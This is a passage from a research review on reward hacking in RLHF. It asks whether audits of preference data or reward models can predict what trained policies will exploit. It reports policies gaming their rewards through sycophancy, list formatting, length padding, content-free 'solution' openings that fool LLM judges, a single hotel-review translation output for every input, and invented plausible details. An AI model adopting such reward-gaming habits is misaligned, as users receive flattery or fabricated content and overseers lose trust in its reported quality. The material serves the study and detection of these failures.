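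Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on their own classifiers' rankings. All four policies in their first experiment used more bold text and more lists than the model they started from, including the policy trained on the baseline classifier, which had favoured lists in only 51% of the edited pairs. The covariance rule suggests that a policy can learn to write lists even when the list itself earns no bonus, because responses with lists may also have qualities the classifier does reward, such as greater length or better organization.

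The training method mattered too. From another starting model, they compared DPO on a single batch of responses with two methods that keep sampling from the changing policy: PPO and DPO in repeated rounds. DPO in rounds amplified the formatting far more than single-batch DPO did, though both queried the same classifier the same number of times. PPO also amplified it more than single-batch DPO. After its first round, on 20,000 pairs, DPO in rounds had already matched the single batch of 60,000. The preference data was identical, but the size of the exploit depended on how often the policy generated new responses and was trained on their scores.

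### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder to forecast than formatting because agreeing with a user is often correct. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted people's choices with 71.3% accuracy on held-out pairs, and a 52-billion-parameter reward classifier trained on the same data was about 72% accurate. This audit of features should therefore have been well placed to forecast what optimization does, if any such audit could.

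No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. A six-point advantage corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry model. Under the odds formula, this small difference multiplies the odds by 11 when β is 0.1 and by about 400 when β is 0.04.

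Sharma and colleagues then optimized against the reward classifier Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This classifier had learned partly from the same data. They tracked three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is praising an argument more when the user claims to like it, answer sycophancy is shifting towards an answer the user suggests, and mimicry is repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. When they used the classifier to choose the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, answer sycophancy and mimicry fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose. Mimicry therefore fell with one method and rose with the other, even though the classifier was the same, but the starting models and prompts also differed. In a separate training run with another classifier, feedback and answer sycophancy rose and mimicry showed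 no clear trend.

The classifier did tend to reward agreement. When the researchers put a request for honest answers before each conversation that the classifier scored, best-of-n sampling selected less sycophantic responses than it did without the request. But the classifier also rewarded truth, and whether agreement or truth scored higher depended on the responses being compared. For 266 common misconceptions, the researchers compared a persuasive response that endorsed the user's error with two kinds of correction. The persuasive response scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, the correction usually scored higher, though on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still won 45% of the time. Reinforcement learning would therefore push a policy towards flattery much less if the policy already writes good explanations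 than if it only contradicts the user.

A later reanalysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), questions how strong the cue was to begin with. It graded how far each response validated the user and, separately, whether the user's claim deserved validation. It then calculated the share of pairs in which the more agreeable response was preferred minus the share in which the less agreeable one was.

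| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, people favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was true than when a moral or interpersonal claim was wrong. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, shows the reverse. A single figure for "agreement" doesn't show this difference, which determines whether a classifier that learns the cue will reward good answers or bad ones. The researchers also point out that a dataset full of valid claims may wrongly teach a classifier that agreement is good in general.

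Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a training experiment with language-model judges, though they did not train policies on these datasets. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained one small policy with a judge whose rubric emphasized the value and another with a judge whose rubric emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the policy trained to favour the value showed inappropriate agreement more often in all 20 pairs. The average gap was 0.34 percentage points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, with no sign that it had stopped growing.

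Someone who read the rubrics could have predicted the direction of the gap every time, but its size is less obvious from the wording. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong", and its gap was 3.97 points. The supportiveness rubric rewarded validating the user's views, and its gap was larger, at 5.98 points. The direction was predictable every time partly because of how the values were selected. Among 20 values drawn at random, some gaps were positive and others were negative.

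### Whether weak cues are amplified at all

The odds formula has no threshold, so even a tiny bonus should raise a feature's frequency a little. One experiment suggests that a cue can have no effect on training until it correlates strongly with the rewarded behaviour. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on factual questions, for which it could search the web, and mathematics problems, for which it could run Python. They attached an irrelevant instruction about answer tags to the factual questions, and could weaken this cue by moving some of the instructions to mathematics problems. After training, they attached the instruction to mathematics problems and counted the extra web searches.

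| Cued training questions that went with search | Extra searches on DeepMath problems (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K problems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect almost disappears between 80% and 70%. If reward classifiers and policies behaved this way in general, a developer could ignore most of the weak cues in a preference dataset.

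The length results make that unlikely. Longer answers won only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, yet length still came to dominate the reward. The two experiments rewarded the cue differently. In the tool experiment the cue was in the prompt and the reward depended only on the correct answer, so a needless search earned nothing, whereas a longer WebGPT answer earned a higher score every time. The formatting and Sudoku experiments don't contradict the threshold either, because their cues were rare but perfectly reliable, since every biased pair favoured the format and every grid ending in 7 was labelled "valid". The threshold concerns how reliable a cue is when it appears, and it may apply only to cues that bring no reward of their own. The evidence for it is also thin, since Yang and colleagues tested it with one cue, one run per setting, 30 training steps and no KL penalty.

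Their other results are more useful for judging size. With the correlation held at 100%, three cues attached to factual questions raised needless searches by 7.7 to 39.2 points. The answer-tag instruction had the largest effect on DeepMath and the smallest on GSM8K. Cues that resembled code, attached to mathematics problems just as consistently, produced little or no needless use of Python. The researchers attribute this to competence. The policy's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, but its accuracy on mathematics hardly moved, so it had learned no new habit there for the cue to trigger. When they attached the code-like cues to factual questions instead, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's meaning mattered as well.

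### Measuring the classifier instead of the data

A defender of known cues can accept all of this and measure the classifier's reliance on a cue instead of using the cue's count in the data. The count was only a proxy for that reliance, which a developer can measure directly once the classifier is trained.

Singhal and colleagues' results support the reply. They computed the correlation between reward and length on sets of eight responses to the same prompt, and it was highest on WebGPT and lowest on Stack. The length shares after training followed the same order, which the counts had not predicted. The sign of the correlation was also informative. A classifier trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data gave rewards that correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* shows that human preferences are a poor substitute for such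 measurements. Reward models and people differed by over 50% in how often they preferred the altered response for vagueness and jargon, but by only about 15% for structured formatting.

But the correlation still doesn't give a ranking within a dataset. Singhal and colleagues also retrained their classifiers on pairs selected by confidence, and on data with extra pairs in which the preferred answer addressed the question and the rejected answer addressed a different one.

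| | WebGPT: correlation | WebGPT: tokens after PPO | RLCD: correlation | RLCD: tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.72 | 230 | 0.67 | 94 |
| Pairs selected by confidence | 0.67 | 141 | 0.57 | 97 |
| Extra mismatched pairs | 0.35 | 139 | 0.43 | 112 |

On WebGPT, classifiers with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 led to answers of almost the same length. On RLCD, the classifier with the lowest correlation led to the longest answers. These are single training runs, but the covariance rule gives a reason to expect such results, because correlation is only one of its terms and retraining a classifier can also change the spread of its scores.

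Razin and colleagues found that this spread, measured as the variance of a reward model's scores on the starting policy's outputs, correlated strongly with how much reward the policy gained in training. A developer who wants to forecast the size of the change should therefore measure the covariance in units of reward, on responses from the policy about to be trained, and divide by the β that training will use. This takes a few samples per prompt and no training. Because the estimate describes only the starting policy, it becomes less reliable as optimization proceeds.

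## The view that optimization finds what the audited data does not show

Samples from the starting policy show how a classifier scores texts the policy already writes. The sceptical view is that the worst exploits are in other texts. Preference data constrains how a reward classifier ranks texts like those in the data, but many scoring rules fit the data equally well and disagree about other texts. Some of those texts will get scores that are too high, and optimization moves the policy towards whatever scores highest.

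Training data can leave a reward undetermined. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of correctness and a yes/no feature for lists, and in every training pair either both answers are lists or neither is. The weight on lists then cancels out of every comparison. Weights of −5, 0 and 5 give the same loss and the same accuracy on held-out pairs, so training leaves the weight at its initial value. If that value was 0.5, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would write far more lists. The Sudoku data in which every grid ended in 1 had the same kind of gap.

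Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) make a more general point in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*: the difference between a learned reward and the true one can grow without bound even if the classifier minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss perfectly. Their formula for the resulting loss of quality divides this difference by β, the KL penalty coefficient, inside an exponential, so an error that does little harm under a strong penalty can ruin a policy under a weak one.

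### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward classifiers trained on the same labelled data can differ when only the random seeds change. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch, each time with different initial weights and a different sample of the same web text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times on the labelled data, which gave them 25 reward classifiers for each task and model size.

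The classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. The largest, with three billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. Yet when two classifiers from different pretraining runs each chose the best of the same 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

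Some of that disagreement may be harmless, since two of the 16 outputs can be about equally good. But classifiers from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen outputs markedly lower than the classifier that chose them did, which suggests that it chose them partly because it overrated them. The gap was smaller for classifiers from the same pretraining run. Reinforcement learning on the Reddit summaries lowered the agreement between classifiers further, especially when the KL weight was small.

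All 25 classifiers for a task learned from the same labels, so an auditor counting words and labels would have produced the same list of cues for each. But part of what earned each policy reward depended on a pretraining seed, so the auditor could not have found it by counting.

### Lists that the labels did not favour

The helpfulness data also produced an exploit that counting would have missed, since lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model against each of five classifiers and against their average, lists rose to about half of all answers for three of the five classifiers and for the average.

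A small bonus is enough to cause this. Going from 8% to 50% raises the odds of a list from 0.087 to 1, a factor of 11.5. By the odds formula, this takes a bonus of β ln 11.5, or about 2.4β. This assumes that lists were about as common in the starting policy's responses as in the data, which is likely, since the researchers had fine-tuned the policy on the preferred responses.

A bonus this small could come from an imbalance that a count would hardly show. With β = 0.1, the bonus is 0.24. If people's preferences contained a bonus of that size, lists would make up about 8.9% of preferred responses and 7.1% of rejected ones. With β = 0.02, the figures would be 8.2% and 7.8%. Roughly equal counts therefore don't establish that a classifier is neutral, although most auditors would rule out lists as a shortcut after seeing them.

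It is also possible that the labels really were neutral and the classifiers rewarded something that often accompanies lists. Similarly, balancing the labels on RLCD did not remove the reward for length.

Counting features in the labeled data predicted exploits better for the Reddit summaries. The preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more from the post. After training against the averaged classifier, summaries were twice as long, and so was the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post. The labels predicted the direction of both changes but not their size. The same research team, using the same training method, thus found two exploits with small signs in the data and one with apparently none.

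### Why averaging classifiers did not help

Averaging five classifiers from different pretraining runs improved quality but did nothing to stop the lists. When the average score determined the best of several Reddit summaries, a larger reward classifier rated the selected summary above the starting policy's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for single classifiers.

Suppose one of five classifiers adds 0.5 to the reward for an odd phrase and the others add nothing. Averaging cuts the bonus to 0.1. If all five add 0.24 for a list, the average also adds 0.24, and including fifty more classifiers with the same bias would not change that. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that as a developer adds classifiers, the policy's quality approaches that of a policy trained on their mean reward, including any bias they share.

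Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the classifiers in an ensemble share errors because they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on texts far from the training data. They tend to disagree about texts near the boundary between good and bad, where disagreement is a useful warning.

This counts against the simplest form of the sceptical view. If the data had left the bonus for lists entirely to chance, some classifiers should have penalized lists, and the average bonus should have been close to zero. Something common to the classifiers, perhaps the pretraining text or a slight imbalance in the labels, must have favoured lists. A developer who found the bonus in one classifier would have had good reason to expect it in others.

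### A judge that accepted answers with no content

A language model prompted to act as a judge has no preference data to audit. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared the policy's answers with reference solutions. The run collapsed, with responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy writing only openings that announced a solution without giving one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that 94% of the outputs became the same phrase.

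Zhao and colleagues tested the fault directly only after the collapse. They submitted ten responses without content, some of them just punctuation, as answers to questions from five test sets. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the judge from the failed run accepted these responses at rates from 25% to 71%, depending on the response. Llama-3-70B had higher acceptance rates, while Claude 4's were at most about 4%.

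Lyu and colleagues' judges had a similar fault with the lone bracket, but their ordinary policy never exploited it. The difference may come from what the policies already wrote. A model that reasons step by step usually begins with an announcement, so it can produce the exploit by stopping early, but nothing it usually writes leads to a lone bracket. Chance also matters, since Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, although the runs differed only in their random seeds.

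### One translation for every sentence

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned translation models to maximize various automatic metrics. For each source sentence, the model generated 12 candidate translations, a metric scored them against a human translation, and training shifted probability towards the higher-scoring candidates.

Optimizing an English-to-German translation model for BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its score on BLEU, a word-matching metric, fell to zero. The model began translating unrelated sentences into nearly the same German text, which praised a hotel's location and helpful staff. The two most common versions accounted for 1,075 outputs on a test set of 3,003 sentences. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 when the human translation was "123" and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine.

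Yan and colleagues traced the text to the parallel sentences used to train the translation model, which included many hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce such sentences. They suspect that BLEURT scored them well because its own training data also came partly from translation corpora. A count could have shown that hotel reviews were common, but it would have given little reason to expect BLEURT to score one well as a translation of "123".

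The exploit also depended on the metric and the language. Optimizing BLEURT for translation into English caused no collapse, which fits the milder effect Pang and colleagues saw when they used it for German-to-English. Optimizing COMET, another learned metric, lowered BLEU but produced no universal sentence.

### Rubrics and errors of meaning

Developers now often reward open-ended answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Exploits of rubric rewards are often harder to describe as words or formats.

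Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit. On medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the new credits at first and 65% by the end. On scientific questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The share did not rise for a policy trained with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and on medical questions it stayed between 15% and 21%.

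The researchers had a language model describe each of 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit, then grouped the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer did not state. In the other 29%, the answer mentioned the right topic or a related idea without making the required point. These are errors of meaning, so a table of words would not have shown them. But in this experiment, these kinds of error were present from the start, and training increased their number while hardly changing the mix. The mix was also nearly the same for both judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors.

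Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, strong models that compared whole answers without the rubric preferred the starting policy's answers. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to rubrics that mostly reward the presence of particular content. An answer that includes all of that content and adds three false claims can earn full marks even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

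Surface habits also contribute to reward exploitation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge grade its answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the answers became uniform and template-like. The researchers suspect this happened because generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts, so a single formatting habit can satisfy them everywhere.

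To make such habits less reliable, the researchers ignored a random half of the criteria at each step. This raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones. The scientific score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when every criterion counted, so stable criteria were at most part of the cause of the decline.

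### What the policy can reach

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that a policy exploits an error in its reward only if it can produce the error's trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. This limit matters because an audit would be hopeless if optimization could find every error. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the conclusion may not hold as well in other domains or with other models.

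Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested reachability by building known faults into a rubric judge. In each run, a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 for one feature. They dated the start of an exploit to the step by which the feature had become common among high-scoring answers and the biased reward had diverged from the unbiased one.

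| Feature earning the bonus | Start on instruction-following tasks | Start on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Blessing phrases | not exploited | step 68 |
| A fixed layout | step 301 | not exploited |
| Praise of the answer itself | step 478 | step 460 |

The bonus was the same in all eight runs, but the policy found one feature after 68 steps and never found two others. Particular words appeared fairly quickly in both settings, which supports the view that lexical cues are good candidates for forecasting what a policy will exploit. However, the distinction between wording and meaning doesn't explain the rest of the table, since blessings and self-praise both carry meaning, yet one appeared early in training and the other late.

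Wang and colleagues found a better predictor in the first 60 steps, before any exploit had started. They compared a feature's odds of appearing in answers that did the task well with its odds of appearing in the others. Among the exploited features in both sets of tasks, the more strongly a feature was associated with good answers, the earlier it was exploited. Each set had three exploited features, so both orderings would match by chance one time in 36. The researchers suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare in their settings.

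How easily a policy can write a feature also affects how fast that feature spreads. The starting model produced the fixed layout in only 66% of attempts when explicitly asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In training, the layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, and raising or lowering the bonus hardly changed that number of steps.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with arithmetic problems. The checker accepted correct answers, but also any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of mostly sound working, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the policy wrote text that looked like code, followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Training with an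 accurate checker gave 85.6%. A forecaster who predicted that the policy would exploit the chosen word would have been right both times, but would not have known in which run accuracy would fall to nearly zero.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. They recorded how common each phrase was at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with wrong answers and to a plateau if they went with right ones. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers faded because the accurate part of the reward discouraged them. But rare phrases that went with right answers often spread as a side effect of the policy improving.

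Lyu and colleagues calculate exposure by multiplying a pattern's frequency by its acceptance rate, which leaves out this connection with real success. Including that connection might improve their ranking, and a developer can estimate it from the starting policy's outputs if there is a trusted way to grade some of them.

### Whether a direct probe would have found them

Defenders of known cues can reasonably reply that lists, stock openings and even the hotel text are still surface features, and that the sceptic has shown only that labels are a poor place to look for them. A developer can test the reward directly before training by editing answers and checking how the score changes. This would have worked better in some of these cases than in others.

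| Exploit | Would counting labels have flagged it? | Would probing the reward have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, more copied Reddit summaries | Yes, the direction | Probably |
| Lists in chat answers | No, counts were about equal | Probably, with enough samples |
| Openings with no content | No labels to count | Yes, with empty or truncated answers |
| Rubric criteria credited on partial evidence | No labels to count | Yes, by comparison with stronger judges |
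| False claims that no criterion covers | No labels to count | Only by judging whole answers without the rubric |
| One German text for every source | No | Perhaps, with an automatic search |

Adding list formatting to otherwise identical answers measures only the reward for the format itself. This test would not have flagged Zhang and colleagues' baseline classifier, although the policy trained with it learned to write more lists. Measuring how reward varies with lists across the policy's own answers would also detect a reward for other features that accompany lists.

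The openings best support the reply. Submitting an empty answer to a judge takes seconds and requires no theory of what training will do. But someone has to think of trying it, and Zhao and colleagues did so only after a policy's outputs had revealed the fault. They then added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to the 160,000 examples used to train a new judge. The new judge accepted almost none of the ten test responses.

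The hotel text is much harder to guess. Ordinary mismatched translations would probably have scored low, so an auditor would have needed to try this particular kind of sentence. A search like the one Wallace and colleagues ran on entailment classifiers might have found it, or returned some other text that the translation model would never write.

A developer can avoid guessing by sampling the policy instead. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for how the average of any measured quantity changes at the optimum, using only the starting policy's outputs and their rewards:

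change in average = covariance of the quantity with e^(r/β) / (average of e^(r/β))

The quantity could be whether an answer is a list, so the formula extends the covariance rule to strong optimization. In the experiments, estimates of the gain in reward usually settled within about a thousand samples per prompt. They settled more slowly when β was small, because a few high-scoring samples then dominate the average. PPO and GRPO fell well short of the optimum, so the result describes the direction of training but doesn't predict where it will stop.

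This method fails on rare outputs, and the sceptical view is strongest there. Suppose the policy gives a content-free answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the judge scores it 1 point above everything else. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no such answer, in which case the estimated change is zero. Yet at β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives content-free answers 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning draws far more samples than a typical audit, from a policy that keeps shifting towards outputs that have already scored well.

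Searching the reward model directly can also miss an exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One model in the study withstood gradient-based attacks, but a policy still learned to exploit it. The study also found that 43% of a trained policy's gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its solutions, so a large part of the gain came from their wording.

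## Can an audit name the cue before training?

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why ChatGPT began to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

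Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis traced most of them to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI then took outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared them with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure doesn't show how large the bonus was. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word, since a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways. By the covariance rule, though, the policy would have learned the word whether the reward favoured the word itself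 or the playfulness that came with it.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, and the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees noticed how often it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

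Testing the reward was simple once someone had proposed a word, but people proposed "goblin" because the policy was already overusing it. Before training, an auditor would have had to test it along with every other word. If a reward prefers the response with a given word in 60% of comparisons, an auditor who tests only that word needs about 150 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. An auditor who tests 50,000 words, with a threshold strict enough to prevent false alarms, needs about 780 comparisons per word. Rarity is the greater obstacle, because if the starting policy writes the word once in 10,000 responses, it takes 1.5 million responses to get 150 comparisons and 7.8 million to get 780.

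An auditor could more easily have predicted that the Nerdy reward would produce whimsical metaphors. But that was roughly what OpenAI wanted, so the prediction would have given nobody a reason to intervene.

### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Wallace and colleagues searched entailment classifiers for single words. A language model can search for features that are harder to express in one word, such as a tone or a habit of citing officials. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, applied this idea to Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They wrote prompts on 20 topics, sampled responses from several open models and scored them. A language model then proposed features that seemed more common among the high-scoring responses. The researchers didn't tell it they were looking for biases, in case it repeated the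 ones already in the literature.

To test a candidate, other language models rewrote responses to add or remove the feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred the version with it and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version without it. The search kept the most promising candidates, generated variations on them and repeated the test. It ended with 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. On new prompts, the effects of ten of the 17 remained statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

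One candidate began with a typo in a sampled answer to a political question. Adding spelling mistakes lowered the reward by 0.40 on average, and doubling words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91. The search settled on triple spaces, a cue that someone working from a list of annotation artifacts would not have thought to check. Triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

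Another candidate, from questions about invented events, was a short quotation attributed to an official. This led the researchers to test a broader feature, false but plausible details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the responses containing them 16% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 2.52 means that people would choose the response with the invented details 93% of the time.

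These two biases probably differ greatly in how well they predict what a policy will exploit. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a feature by about 60, so a policy that starts out triple-spacing one answer in a million would triple-space only about 60 in a million at the optimum. A bonus of 2.52 multiplies the odds by nearly 90 billion, and language models often invent details without encouragement. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because the texts are too unlike what it writes, but they did not train a policy to test this.

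They tested whether the first step of the search misses features by planting a bias towards one of three features in a reward model and checking whether the language model proposed it. The language model could propose the feature even when the bonus was small relative to the noise in the scores. Its success depended heavily on how many of the sampled responses had the feature, and was highest when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal, although ten trials per setting leave the exact rates uncertain. A rare word like "goblin" would therefore be hard to find. Repeated variation helps somewhat, since the search reached triple spaces from a sample that contained only a typo.

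*RewardExplainer* (2026) found similar candidates in a smaller search. It generated explanations for 50 response pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and checked them with edited responses. The six suspected biases included redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

Language models can also propose cues from the training data, before any classifier has been trained. *UNMASK* has a language model write each candidate cue as a short test that a computer can run, such as whether the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". The advantage over counting single words was clearest on public comments labelled for toxicity. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the eight identity groups marked in the dataset, while the ten cues that *UNMASK* selected covered six. An auditor using those cues would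 have had a much better chance of foreseeing the damage that detoxification did to text about minorities.

### Measuring biases that somebody already suspects

Instead of searching for biases, a developer can measure a fixed list of suspected ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* for five reward models, four recent and one older model based on DeBERTa. They found that a suspected bias can be present in every model but differ in direction between models.

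The length test used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a padded correct one of about 477. The DeBERTa model ranked the ordinary correct answer above the wrong one no more often than chance, but usually ranked the padded correct answer above it. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage verbosity, were more likely to reject a correct answer once it was padded, so an auditor who assumed that reward models favour longer answers would have been wrong about them.

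Even for one model, the direction of the length effect depends on the texts. Skywork-V2-8B was one of the models that penalized padding in the mathematics test, but its scores rose with length across the responses in RewardBench 2 (rank correlation 0.27). That correlation may partly reflect better content in longer answers.

Hedging gave a more consistent result. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five reward models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, though a sensible model should do the reverse. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. It is therefore safer to predict that policies trained on any of these models will sound too certain than to predict anything about length.

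All five also favoured agreement with the user. On questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues state that they did not examine how far policies learn these biases, and that the starting policy and the training algorithm may matter too.

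A policy cannot exploit everything a reward model learns. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 reward models on different random subsets of the same preference data, with each pair in 20 of the subsets. They defined a pair's memorization score as the average probability of the right choice under models trained on that pair, minus the average under models that were not. They then looked for features of the pairs that predicted the score.

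The users' strength of preference mattered most. In PRISM, which has responses from 21 language models, the next most important factor was which model had written each response. In Community Alignment, it was the user's level of education. Almost all the less educated users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the reward models handled their choices poorly unless the training data included those pairs. An audit should flag the effects of authorship and education as faults in the reward model, but only authorship as a possible exploit, because a policy can imitate a favoured model's style but cannot change who is asking the question. Fein and colleagues found some support for the authorship effect in their five models, whose scores correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1, though some reached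 0.2 to 0.4.

Verhoeven and colleagues also give a reason not to audit a reward model on its own training data. Their reward models relied on length when judging unfamiliar pairs but had memorized many of the training pairs where length pointed to the wrong answer. Scores on the training pairs therefore make the length shortcut look weaker than it will be on a policy's new responses. The researchers point out that these findings are statistical associations and do not establish what happens inside the models.

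Demographic statements are a suspected cue that has a large measured effect but that a policy is unlikely to write. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B on upvoted answers from a legal advice forum. When answers were identical except for their openings, the model preferred the one that began "I am a woman." to the one that began "I am a man." 90% of the time, and to the one with no such opening 99% of the time. When they put "I am a woman." only before the worse of two answers, accuracy fell by 18 points from about 79%.

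This bias would rank among the worst in any audit by effect size. But a chatbot giving legal advice rarely begins by stating a gender, so the exploit might never appear during training. Kumar and colleagues present their prefixes as a diagnostic tool, not as text that people would naturally write. The result still matters because the same preference could affect answers that reveal identity in more ordinary ways.

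### Rehearsing the training

An auditor can optimize against the reward and observe what changes, rather than guess what a policy will write. Best-of-n sampling takes the least compute and can reveal preferences that edited pairs miss. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), four reward models tended to score the response without a keyword higher when two responses had similar content, but all four gave higher average rewards to responses with the keyword during best-of-n sampling. Presumably the sampled responses with the keyword also differed in other ways that raised their reward.

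Its record as a forecast is mixed. It was right about copying for Pham and colleagues' Qwen policy but wrong about it for a Llama policy. In Sharma and colleagues' work, it lowered one kind of sycophancy that reinforcement learning raised.

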